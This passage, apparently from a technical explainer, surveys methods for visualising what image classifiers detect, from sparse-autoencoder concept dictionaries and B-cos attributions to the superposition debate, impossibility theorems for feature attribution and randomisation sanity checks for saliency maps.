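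To make such a picture for channel k, software starts from random noise and computes the gradient of the channel's activation Aₖ with respect to every pixel. It changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this hundreds of times:

x ← x + η × ∂Aₖ/∂x

Here x is the picture and η is a small step size. These steps alone usually produce a fine, noisy pattern that activates the channel strongly but does not look like anything recognisable. The software therefore shifts, rotates and rescales the picture slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the channel after such changes can build up. It also suppresses very fine detail. The recognisable eyes and wheels in the finished pictures depend partly on these choices, and researchers have since found mathematical reasons to doubt how much the pictures reveal.

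Olah and colleagues used the pictures to build a "semantic dictionary". In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier also known as InceptionV1, every position has 528 activations, one per channel. These numbers are hard for a viewer to interpret, so the dictionary replaces each one with its channel's picture and lists the most active channels first. On a dog's head, for example, the first entries might be pictures of floppy ears and snouts.

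The software makes one picture for each position of the 14 by 14 grid. Each picture is generated to maximise the mixture of activations at that position, rather than a single channel, and is drawn larger where the activations are stronger. Using the mixture avoids the assumption that every channel has its own meaning, but viewers still have to decide what each picture shows.

Both methods show what a network detects, so both would show the horse detector in the toy network from the first section, even though it has no effect on the answer. Concept relevance propagation, which Reduan Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2023, shows only channels that contribute to a score. It adapts LRP, which distributes a class score backwards through the layers. Suppose three channels in a late layer have received 6, 3 and 1 from a score of 10. Ordinary LRP passes all three amounts back to the pixels and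 draws a single map. Concept relevance propagation sets the 3 and the 1 to zero and passes back only the 6 to make a map for the first channel, then does the same for each of the others. The three maps add up to the ordinary one. In the toy network, the horse detector's map would be blank. These maps have the same problem with saturation as LRP.

### Splitting a patch into concepts

A channel may respond to several unrelated things, and then neither a single name nor a single picture describes it well. Many researchers therefore look for concepts in combinations of activations, using a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small second network that rewrites a list of activations x as a sum of a few standard lists:

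x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Each d is a fixed list of numbers that stands for one concept, each z is that concept's strength in this particular input, and b is a constant list. Together, the d's are called the dictionary. Training the SAE adjusts the dictionary to bring the sum as close as possible to x while keeping nearly all the z's at zero. Nobody specifies the concepts in advance. Researchers hope that a dictionary that can describe millions of inputs with a few entries each will contain entries that make sense to people.

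PatchSAE, which Hyesu Lim and colleagues published in 2025, applies this to CLIP, a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained on captioned pictures to give an image and its caption similar lists of numbers. The image network is a transformer. PatchSAE rewrites the state of each patch separately, so every concept has one strength per patch, and these strengths form its heat map. A photograph of a street might have one map for wheels, another for brickwork and thousands of blank ones.

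Because these maps display activations, they don't show which concepts affected an answer. The positions they mark are also uncertain, because attention mixes information from other patches into each patch's state.

### A dictionary with parents and children

*CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach into a "concept foundation model" meant for classification, captioning and segmentation. The idw press release *When AI reveals what it sees* (2026) describes the model as an explanatory layer for existing vision models. It gives the example of a mole that a vision model correctly identifies as malignant without anyone knowing why.

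CFM first reduces the noise in CLIP's patch states by averaging each patch's state with those of patches that show similar things. A small added layer estimates which patches belong together. It was trained on 1,000 images to imitate DINO, a network that is good at grouping the parts of an object. The averaging makes the concept maps smoother, but the maps then describe the averaged states. A cell on a boat's hull may be bright partly because of CLIP's states for the rest of the hull. The maps can therefore be faithful to CFM, which uses the averaged states for its answers, without being faithful to the original CLIP.

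An SAE then represents each patch using a dictionary of 8,192 concepts, of which about 12 are active per patch. Training used roughly 2 billion patches. The dictionary is nested. Its first group contains about 65 concepts, and five more groups follow, each larger than the last. During training, the first group alone has to reconstruct every patch as well as it can, then the first two groups together, and so on up to the whole dictionary. Because the first group has so few concepts, it has to learn broad ones, and the later groups fill in details.

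To find out which concepts belong together, CFM measures how often they occur in the same patch. Concept i counts as a parent of concept j if it is active nearly everywhere that j is:

C(i, j) = (total strength of j in patches where i is also active) / (total strength of j in all patches)

Suppose "sailboat" is active in four patches, with strengths of 5, 3, 1 and 1, and "ship" is active in the first two. C(ship, sailboat) is 8/10, or 0.8. If "ship" has a total strength of 40 across many patches and 12 of that falls on the sailboat, then C(sailboat, ship) is 0.3. With CFM's threshold of 0.75, "ship" is a parent of "sailboat" but not the other way round. Comparing single patches matters because cows usually appear in photographs with fields, so a comparison of whole images could make "field" a parent of "cow". Wittenmayer and colleagues chose 0.75 by inspecting the resulting families and taking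 the lowest value that did not produce false children.

Parent concepts help CFM name the more detailed ones. CLIP can turn words and images into comparable lists of numbers, so CFM gives each concept the word whose list is most similar to the concept's own. This works for broad concepts but goes wrong for detailed ones, because their lists contain only what their parents' lists leave out. For example, CFM named the concept for baked potatoes "Inspiron", a line of laptops. When it first added the list of the parent concept, "potatoes", it found the right name.

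Wittenmayer and colleagues assess the overlays with a measure they call locality. For each region that people have labelled in an image, they find the concept map with the highest IoU. On COCO-Stuff, a set of everyday photographs, this IoU averaged 44.5% for CFM and 34.6% for PatchSAE. However, the best-matching concept can differ from image to image. A stricter measure allows only one concept per label across all images, and CFM scored 13.1% on it. Some of this drop is expected because a dictionary with separate entries for many kinds of boat has no single concept that covers every region labelled "boat". Still, the drop means that a good fit between a map and an object in one photograph is weak evidence that the concept stands for that kind of object in general.

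Labelled regions can also miss real concepts. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a ship's mast, which nobody had marked, and the white stripe on a dog's face, which was only part of a larger marked region. Its C²-score needs no labels. It averages the features from another network, DINOv2, over the highlighted pixels in each image, then measures how similar these averages are across images, giving more weight to images in which the concept is stronger. The score is the average similarity minus what a random concept with random maps would get. CFM scored 0.465 and PatchSAE about 0.30. However, DINOv2 is the successor of the network that CFM imitates when it groups patches, so this test may favour CFM.

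Wittenmayer and colleagues also recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Participants saw the five images that activated a concept most strongly, with the active regions highlighted, and rated from 1 to 5 how consistent they were. The questions covered 908 concepts and 92 controls made of random images and regions. Five people were to answer each question. Participants rated more than half of the concepts mostly or completely consistent, and over 80% of ratings were at least 3. Rarely active concepts were rated slightly more consistent than common ones, probably because they are more specific.

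These results are encouraging, but they cover only each concept's five best images. A concept that looks clear in those may be much less clear in patches where it is weakly active. The participants did not rate PatchSAE's concepts in the same way, so the study doesn't show that people prefer CFM's. The study also excluded anyone who gave a random control set a 4 or 5. This removed careless answers, but it also meant that none of the remaining participants could have rated a control highly.

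The evidence for the family relations is weaker than it first appears. Wittenmayer and colleagues gave 1,000 parent-child pairs to GPT-5.5, a language model that can read images, and report that CFM had the direction right in 79.79% of cases. That percentage covers only the 376 pairs in which GPT-5.5 rated both concepts as consistent and found a clear direction. Its answer matched CFM's in 300 of them, or 30% of the original 1,000. The evidence for the names is stronger. When a smaller model checked whether the ten strongest concepts were present in each photograph, CFM's names beat randomly drawn ones by 42.8 percentage points, compared with 26.2 and 20.4 for two earlier methods.

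The SAE captures about 73% of the variation in the patches. CFM discards the rest, but this reduces performance surprisingly little. A simple classifier trained on CFM's concepts reached 78.9% on ImageNet, the standard test with 1,000 classes, while one trained directly on CLIP reached 80.2%. In segmentation, CFM's average score was 41.3, compared with 41.4 for the same system without the SAE. Because the final classifier is a weighted sum of concept strengths, CFM can also calculate how much each concept added to a class score. This shows which concepts an answer used, which is a clear advance on displaying activations alone. But CFM can't use the same method to calculate how the pixels produced the concepts.

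### Concepts that add up to the class score

FaCT, an image classifier from the same research institute, fills this gap by using a special type of network. In a B-cos network, each unit has a list of weights ŵ with a total length of 1. The unit multiplies the inputs by the weights and adds them up, as usual, but then shrinks the result according to how well the input's pattern matches the weights:

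output = |cos(ŵ, x)|^(B−1) × (ŵ · x)

The cosine is 1 or −1 if the pattern matches exactly, apart from its strength and sign, and 0 if it doesn't match at all. B controls how much a poor match reduces the unit's output, and there are no added constants. If B = 2, the weights are 1 and 0, and the two input pixels have values of 3 and 4, then the ordinary weighted sum is 3 and the cosine is 3/5, so the output is 3 × 3/5 = 1.8. A weighted sum with adjusted weights of 0.6 and 0 gives the same result, since 0.6 × 3 + 0 × 4 = 1.8. Every unit can be rewritten this way, so for any given image the whole network reduces to a single weighted sum of the pixels, with weights that change from image to image.

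FaCT inserts an SAE between two layers of such a network. The SAE's encoder also has no added constants, and the later layers receive only the SAE's reconstruction. Any information that the SAE fails to capture is lost to the classifier too, so it can't influence the answer behind the overlay's back. Two equations therefore hold exactly:

activation of a concept = sum of the contributions of all pixels

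class score = sum of the contributions of all concepts

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a school bus. A concept for the colour yellow, found in an early layer, contributes 4.3% of the "school bus" score. A wheel concept in a late layer also contributes, and the network uses it for other vehicles too. For each concept, an overlay shows which pixels its activation came from, without enlarging a coarse grid. FaCT can also calculate how much the early concepts contributed to the late ones. In a user study, people found its concepts more interpretable than those of earlier methods.

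Because the contributions add up exactly, the overlay is guaranteed to account for the whole score, which Grad-CAM doesn't offer. But the contributions can't be used to predict what would happen if the image changed. In the two-pixel example, the second pixel contributes exactly 0, so an overlay would leave it blank. Yet if we set that pixel to 0, the input matches the weights perfectly and the output rises from 1.8 to 3. The second pixel had lowered the output by making the match worse, and the adjusted weights already included this effect.

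As with Integrated Gradients, the same total can be divided in other ways. If we start from two black pixels and switch on the first and then the second, the output rises from 0 to 3 and then falls to 1.8, which gives contributions of 3 and −1.2. FaCT's division has the advantage of following the calculation that the network performs, but "4.3% of the score" doesn't mean that a bus of another colour would score 4.3% lower. The sums would stay exact even if someone had given the yellow concept the wrong name. They hold only for networks built in this way, so FaCT can't explain a conventional network that is already in use.

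### Neurons or combinations of neurons

All these SAEs rest on the assumption that a network's own units are the wrong thing to draw. The main argument for this is the superposition hypothesis. Networks may need to represent many more concepts than they have neurons (channels, in an image network), so they store each concept as a direction, meaning a particular combination of activations, and these directions overlap.

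Two neurons can represent three concepts if the three directions lie 120 degrees apart. When only the first concept is present at a strength of 1, reading along its direction gives 1, and reading along either of the others gives −0.5, which a ReLU turns into 0. When two concepts are present together, the reading for each is only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the arrangement works well as long as most concepts are absent most of the time. However, a heat map of a single neuron would be misleading. If the first neuron lies along the first direction, its activation is −0.5 for both the second and third concepts, so its map shows both the same way. An SAE is supposed to recover all three concepts.

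The evidence that SAEs succeed is mixed. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a language model usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computation. CFM's small losses show that this needn't happen in image classification. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* raises the possibility that, even if superposition is real, many of the recovered directions don't correspond to anything a person can name. SAEs have even produced sensible-looking concepts from untrained networks.

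Early evidence also favoured drawing neurons. Bau and colleagues mixed a network's channels into random combinations that carried the same information, and far fewer of these combinations matched a label than the original channels did. Channels therefore match nameable things better than arbitrary directions do, though SAEs don't pick arbitrary directions either.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field was wrong to abandon neurons. He had helped find the examples that made superposition popular. In one of them, a car detector in InceptionV1 seemed to spread its signal over unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later. Cammarata now says that nothing was being stored, because no later neuron reads the car signal back out of the dog neurons. He also says that, to his knowledge,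 nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

Cammarata's other main evidence from images comes from retraining. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, the smallest networks should have had the most of it. Instead, their neurons represented broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several specific ones. This is a good argument against superposition in that family of networks. However, it doesn't make the original InceptionV1's concepts any easier to draw, and "easy to interpret" is a judgment about how a neuron looks to a person, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

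Cammarata gives preliminary figures for a language model, Qwen3-32B. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two poles. About 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A project he had started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the change to better tools and more modern models. He thinks much of what remains comes from neurons extending their original job to neighbouring ones. For instance, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

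The percentages depend on what counts as one function and on how many weak activations are included, and Cammarata warns against treating them as precise. He calls the whole essay a working hypothesis. That seems right, because many odd combinations can be made to look reasonable after the fact by saying that the neuron's function has expanded. A description is more convincing if it predicts how the neuron will respond to new images.

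*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this kind on a newer language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a judge model used it to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, which is a fairly easy comparison. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced it with activations simulated from its description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They also found that most neurons have either a single role or one that matters far more than the rest, though some have several unrelated roles.

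They also report that setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they tested to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 2.9%. This matters for overlays because people can describe the strong activations best. But the result comes from one model, of a type that uses only a few of its parts for each token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep if loss was allowed to rise by the same 2.9%. The largest Gemma 3 model needed 21.5% of its neurons for each token, while the smallest needed 37.9%, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons. A complete display of the neurons in use would therefore get more crowded as such models grow, even if every neuron had a clear name.

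Other researchers were less enthusiastic about the essay. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds it interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. The same article reports Cammarata's new view that a famous neuron that responds to both cats and cars detects a V shape common to both. If so, a program like *Network Dissection* could have wrongly labelled the neuron "cat" or "car" because its list of names lacked the right one, even without any superposition.

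Both sides could be partly right. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects concepts to overlap in a transformer's residual stream (the running state of each token, which every layer adds to) but not in the neurons inside the layers. She argues that there is more need to compress information in the residual stream, and that overlap everywhere would cause too much interference. CFM and PatchSAE draw the states of patches rather than individual neurons, so they could still need an SAE even if Cammarata is right about neurons.

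## What mathematical results rule out

Attribution maps and synthetic feature pictures come from exact formulas, so researchers can prove some of their limits without testing any networks. Most of these proofs concern what a viewer can predict from the overlay. Someone who sees a region marked in red usually expects the score to change in a certain way if the region changes, and several popular methods can't guarantee that it will.

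### One attribution, opposite behaviour

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions of all p features add up to f(x) − f(baseline), as they do in Integrated Gradients.

Linearity concerns models that add up a separate function of each feature, f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ). For these models, a linear method gives each feature the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients has this property too, and so does SHAP, a widely used method based on the Shapley value. SHAP usually averages the model's output over many baselines taken from the training data.

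If a model has only one feature, completeness alone determines the attribution, which must be f(x) − f(baseline). The table uses a baseline of 0.

| Model | Input | Slope at the input | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| x(x − 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x(1 − x) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| x(3 − x) | 2 | −1 | +2 |

In the first row, the attribution of 0 suggests that the feature doesn't matter, but raising it from 1 to 1.1 raises the output from 0 to 0.11. In the last row, the attribution is positive, but raising the feature from 2 to 2.1 lowers the output from 2 to 1.89. Both attributions correctly give the total change in output from the baseline, and are misleading only as predictions of the effect of changing the feature further. In the two-pixel B-cos network, one pixel likewise contributed exactly 0 but lowered the output.

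Bilodeau and colleagues turn such examples into a theorem by treating the user's question as a hypothesis test. Suppose a user wants to know whether raising a feature raises or lowers the score, and may apply any rule to the attribution, even one that involves tossing a coin. The rule's specificity is its lowest success rate among models whose score rises, and its sensitivity is its lowest success rate among models whose score falls. Someone who ignores the attribution and always answers "rises" gets 100% and 0%, and someone who tosses a coin gets 50% and 50%. The theorem shows that no rule can do better than this kind of guessing:

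specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The first two rows of the table show why. Both models have an attribution of 0, so any rule must answer "falls" with the same probability, h, for both. It is right about the first model with probability 1 − h and about the second with probability h, and these probabilities always add up to 1.

Pairs like this exist for every input and every attribution. Suppose a model's output is 7 − x for x between 1 and 3, so it falls from 6 at x = 1 to 5 at x = 2. Between x = 0 and x = 1, the output can follow any straight line that ends at 6. If the output at x = 0 is 0, the attribution at x = 2 is 5 − 0 = 5. If it is 5, the attribution is 0, and if it is 8, the attribution is −3. The model behaves the same way near x = 2 in all three cases. Linearity extends the construction to many features, because we can build a model by adding one such function per feature.

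The proof assumes that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user cares about, as a black image normally does. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and are piecewise linear further away. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition because they can reproduce any piecewise linear function.

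People draw the kind of conclusion that the theorem shows to be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis of cancer trials in which Ruishan Liu, James Zou and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's measure of survival.

### How often this happens, and what to do instead

Bilodeau and colleagues checked whether models on which every rule fails are rare in practice, starting with a simple family, axⁿ − x, which includes x(x − 1). They drew a at random from a bell curve, set x to 1, and used baselines whose average nth power was between 0.5 and 1. In 25% to 50% of these models, the attribution and the slope had opposite signs.

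They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. Five were tables, on subjects such as credit approval and the age of abalone, and three were sets of small images. For 20 test examples per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. They used the attributions to predict whether raising the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around the input) did much better on some of the tables, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

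The image results are limited evidence against heat maps because each feature was a single pixel and the team tested a sample of ten pixels. People who look at a heat map usually care about regions, and an attribution may be more informative about a whole region than about one of its pixels. The results on tables are harder to dismiss because each column means something by itself. For example, an applicant might well ask whether a higher income would help.

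The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to state the question precisely and then run the model on changed inputs. To find out whether a feature matters, one tries n random values of it and answers "yes" if any of them changes the output by more than ε. This never raises a false alarm. If the model's slope can't exceed L and the values come from a range of width δ, the chance of detecting a feature that matters is at least

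1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

Without the limit on the slope, the output could change only in a range so narrow that random values would miss it. If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, 30 runs detect the feature about 96% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect it more than 90% of the time. That is 32 times as many runs as for the occlusion map described earlier, which also answers a precise question about what happens when a grey square covers a given region.

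*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) also argues for tying explanations to tasks. It traces the history of heat maps for images, attention weights for text, and explanations of networks that process graphs. In each field, researchers introduced methods with simple demonstrations but no guarantees for any real task, and later evaluations gave conflicting results about when the methods worked. The review shows that the lack of guarantees isn't limited to one formula, though it can't prove that a general-purpose explanation is impossible.

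### Ranking features that carry the same information

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a different kind of limit, which concerns what happens when someone trains a model again. They ask for a ranking of features with three properties:

- It is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first more importance.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that retraining might produce.
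- It is complete if it decides every pair, without ties. This has nothing to do with attributions adding up to the output.

No ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete if two equally good models put a pair of correlated features in opposite orders. A complete ranking has to put one of the two features above the other. If the ranking is also stable, it keeps that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them.

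Stated like this, the theorem is almost obvious, and Caraker and colleagues call the proof deliberately simple. The theorem depends on the assumption that retraining reverses the order, which they call the Rashomon property. They argue that this property holds when two features are interchangeable in the data and training involves randomness but doesn't favour either feature.

The proof is also written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The full project contains 305 theorems and lemmas, and the checking exposed two contradictions in an early set of axioms. The central theorem assumes only the Rashomon property, and experiments are needed to determine whether real models have it.

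Caraker and colleagues trained 50 tree-based models on 30 measurements of breast tumours. Two of the measurements, a tumour's largest perimeter and largest area, have a correlation of 0.98, and their order in the SHAP importance ranking changed in 48% of comparisons between models. Across all 435 pairs of measurements, 37% changed order more than a tenth of the time. With neural networks, 87% of pairs did. Recalculating SHAP for a single fixed network with different random samples changed the order that often in only 11% of pairs, so most of the instability came from retraining.

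The features have to be similarly important as well as correlated, despite the paper's subtitle. In data on 32,581 loans, a borrower's age had a correlation of 0.86 with the length of their credit history, but age was about three times as important and the order of the two never changed.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging importance scores over many retrained models and reporting ties. Averaging over 25 models reduced the share of reversals to below 1% in artificial data, but only from 44.8% to 29.8% for the tumour's perimeter and area.

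These results are mostly about which columns of a table matter overall, whereas an overlay is about one image or text. But the same problem can arise in images, because neighbouring pixels are often strongly correlated and either of a dog's eyes may be enough to identify it. If two equally accurate networks depended on different eyes, no single heat map could be faithful to both. The theorem is therefore a reason not to present one network's heat map as showing which parts of a dog matter for recognising dogs in general. The map can still be trusted as a description of that network as far as the theorem is concerned, because it doesn't have to stay the same after retraining.

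Caraker and colleagues also say Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no method can satisfy both completeness and linearity. That is a mistake, since Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both.

### Guided backpropagation redraws the input

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain why guided backpropagation produces crisp pictures that hardly depend on the class. They start with a small, untrained convolutional network with random weights. If it has enough filters (sets of weights that each detect one pattern), its guided backpropagation map is approximately the input image, whichever class the map is computed for.

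A patch of two pixels with the values (1, 0) shows how this happens. Each filter is also a pair of numbers, so it has a direction. The ReLU switches off every filter that points away from the patch. Three of the filters that stay on might be (0.7, −0.7), (1, 0) and (0.7, 0.7). An ordinary gradient multiplies each filter by a signal from the later layer and adds the results. With random signals of 1, −1 and −1, the sum is (−1, −1.4), which doesn't resemble the patch. Guided backpropagation removes the negative signals. When there are many filters, the remaining positive signals are spread evenly over all the directions on the patch's side, so the parts of the filters perpendicular to the patch cancel. With equal positive signals, the three example filters add up to (2.4, 0), which matches the original patch except in brightness. Repeating this for every patch reproduces the photograph.

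Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, are enough for an error below 0.1. They extend the argument to deeper random networks. In the small random network, plain gradients produce only noise. The deconvnet does too, unless the network includes max-pooling, a common step that makes the deconvnet behave much like guided backpropagation.

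The proof doesn't directly apply to trained networks, whose filters no longer point evenly in all directions. In a trained VGG-16 classifier, the guided map of a tabby cat only partly recovered the image, leaving out some of the background. But the map stayed almost the same when Nie and colleagues switched to randomly chosen classes, as expected from the theory. The theory also fits guided backpropagation's failure in randomisation tests.

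Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, derive a similar result under milder assumptions. Their result also covers a common variant of LRP that passes relevance back only through positive weights. They conclude, more favourably, that such maps show the input information a network uses in its decision. This may be partly true of trained networks, where some of the input disappears from the map. But a map that looks almost the same for every class can't show why the network preferred one class to another. And since a random network can also produce a clear outline of the cat, such an outline isn't evidence that the network has learned to recognise cats.

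### What a synthetic picture leaves open

The synthetic pictures in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* are also limited because they show an input that activates part of a network as strongly as possible, and the highest point of a function reveals little about the rest of it. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this by considering a user who has the inputs that produce a unit's highest and lowest activations, along with both values, and wants to predict the unit's activation for a new input.

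This user can fail even when units compute only a weighted sum. Suppose one unit computes 0.9 × horse + 0.1 × watermark and another computes 0.1 × horse + 0.9 × watermark, where "horse" and "watermark" stand for how strongly each pattern is present, from 0 to 1. Both units reach their maximum of 1 when both patterns are fully present and their minimum of 0 when neither is, so their synthetic pictures would be identical. But for a horse without a watermark, the first unit's activation is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1.

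A user who knows the highest and lowest activations can guess the midpoint without looking at any picture and never be wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the pictures can guarantee a smaller error. The pictures can't even guarantee that the user will correctly predict whether a new activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. This remains true if the user knows that the function that produces the activation is convex or never decreases. The user can predict activations reliably if the function is constant or is a straight line with a single input. If the function's output can change only slowly as the input changes, the user can at least tell which extreme is closer.

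The team also tested whether a real network processes synthetic pictures in the same way as photographs. They made pictures for the class units in the last layer of InceptionV1 and compared the activations in each earlier layer with those for photographs of the same class. A score of 1 means the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 means the similarity between photographs of different classes. In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the synthetic pictures scored close to 0, so a synthetic cat was about as similar to a photographed cat as a photographed aeroplane would be. The similarity rose only in the last third.

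Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the pictures don't explain how networks process natural images, and the evidence is strong for class units in this network. Differences in the earliest layers might be harmless, since a drawing of a cat can have unusual edges and colours, but the mismatch extends into layers that are supposed to detect parts of objects. The test didn't cover the pictures in the semantic dictionary, which are made for units in the middle of the network. Its results support the team's advice to use synthetic pictures to form ideas about a unit and to look at real photographs as well. Even then, someone with access to a network can alter such displays to mislead people while keeping the network's outputs practically the same.

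### What the theorems leave possible

The theorem about complete and linear methods is a worst-case result. A rule counts as a failure if it fails for even one model in the class, and training might never produce that model. The theorem by Geirhos and colleagues likewise requires good predictions for every possible input, including images of pure noise, while most users care only about photographs. Neither theorem shows that a particular display of a particular network is wrong.

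The first theorem doesn't apply to linear models. In the earlier example of the two investments, dividing each contribution by the amount invested gives the slope, which is the same for changes of any size. But the units in the example with the horse and the watermark were also linear, so linearity doesn't make synthetic pictures reliable.

Tiny changes to the input are another exception. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if the change is small enough, the plain gradient always shows whether an output is sensitive to a feature, whereas complete and linear methods can still fail. But the gradient doesn't show how small the change must be. That depends on how quickly the gradient changes around the input, and Smilkov and colleagues saw it change sharply between photographs that looked identical.

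Only some restrictions on the class of networks help. A limit on the slope makes direct queries reliable, but complete and linear attributions can still fail under the same limit. Geirhos and colleagues suggest designing networks whose structure makes guarantees possible. The B-cos design does this in part, but it guarantees only that the contributions add up to the network's output.

The first theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM or attention maps, because they are not complete in its sense, but that doesn't make them more reliable. No one has proved that they predict the effects of changes. Sometimes they seem not to, since the Grad-CAM map still marked the dog when the network labeled the image an airliner with near certainty.

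## Tests that scramble the network or its labels

The theorems don't cover Grad-CAM, attention maps or most displays of learned concepts, but an experiment can test any overlay. Everything a network has learned is in its weights. If someone replaces the weights with random numbers and the heat map over the elephant stays the same, the map can't have been showing anything the network learned.

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One scrambles the weights of a trained network. The other trains a network on scrambled labels and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the right labels.

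### Random weights

Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3, a classifier for everyday photographs, and two kinds of small network that recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing. In the main version of the test, they scrambled the weights of the layer that outputs the class scores, then those of each layer below it in turn, until the whole network was scrambled. They drew a new map after each step, of which Inception v3 needed 17. They also scrambled single layers while leaving all the others intact, to see whether a map depends more on early or late layers.

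To compare two maps, they ranked the pixels in each by importance and calculated how well the rankings agreed, once using signed values and once using absolute values. For photographs, they also compared the directions of edges and calculated SSIM, a standard measure of whether two images have the same local structure. When they compared real maps with pure noise, the average score over 50 photographs was within 0.005 of zero on every measure, so a high score indicates a real resemblance.

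Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed along with the weights, so the team counts both methods as passing. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, failed for the same reason. In one example, the guided backpropagation map for a network that estimates children's ages from X-rays of their bones was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a network with random weights. The proof by Nie and colleagues predicts this result for random networks. Grad-CAM's pass was less clear on Inception v3, where its maps stayed about as close to the originals, measured by SSIM, as those of the two failing methods.

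The team then ran the same photographs through an edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no neural network. The results looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps, especially the guided ones. To explain how a network can end up drawing edges, they work through a very small one, which applies a single 3 by 3 filter everywhere, replaces negative results with zero and adds up the rest. The gradient for a pixel is then

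∂S/∂x = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a₉w₉

The w's are the filter's nine weights. Each a is 1 if the corresponding unit near the pixel is active and 0 if it isn't. In a patch of plain sky, the same units are active around every pixel, so the gradient is the same throughout. At the elephant's outline, the pattern of active units changes, and so does the gradient. The outline therefore shows up in the map even if the weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

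### Why Integrated Gradients looked unchanged

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. After several steps of scrambling, viewers could still make out the shape of a bird in the maps for Inception v3, and the rankings by absolute value still agreed with those from the original maps. But when the team kept the signs, the agreement fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were scrambled.

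Both methods multiply a value from the image by a value from the network. Take a white digit on a black background, with black as the baseline. Every background pixel is 0, so its attribution is 0 whatever the weights are. Every pixel of the digit is 1, so its attribution is just the gradient (or the average gradient). Suppose three of these pixels have attributions of 0.8, 0.5 and −0.6 in the trained network and −0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 in the scrambled one. If the overlay shows absolute values, all three are bright against black both times, and the digit looks equally well explained. The scrambled network's attributions are arbitrary, but this shows only in the signs, two of which have flipped.

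*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) recounts a reply from Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, who showed that the method passes when the test uses signed values. That result does not extend to the usual overlay, because software often drops the signs. Even when the overlay shows the signs in two colours, a viewer who only checks whether the colour falls on the bird would notice nothing wrong.

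### Shuffled labels

For the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the digits and the clothing, so that a picture of a 7 might have the label 3. They trained networks until their answers matched the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training images. A network can do this only by memorising, since the shuffled labels have no connection to the images, and the trained networks did no better than chance on new images.

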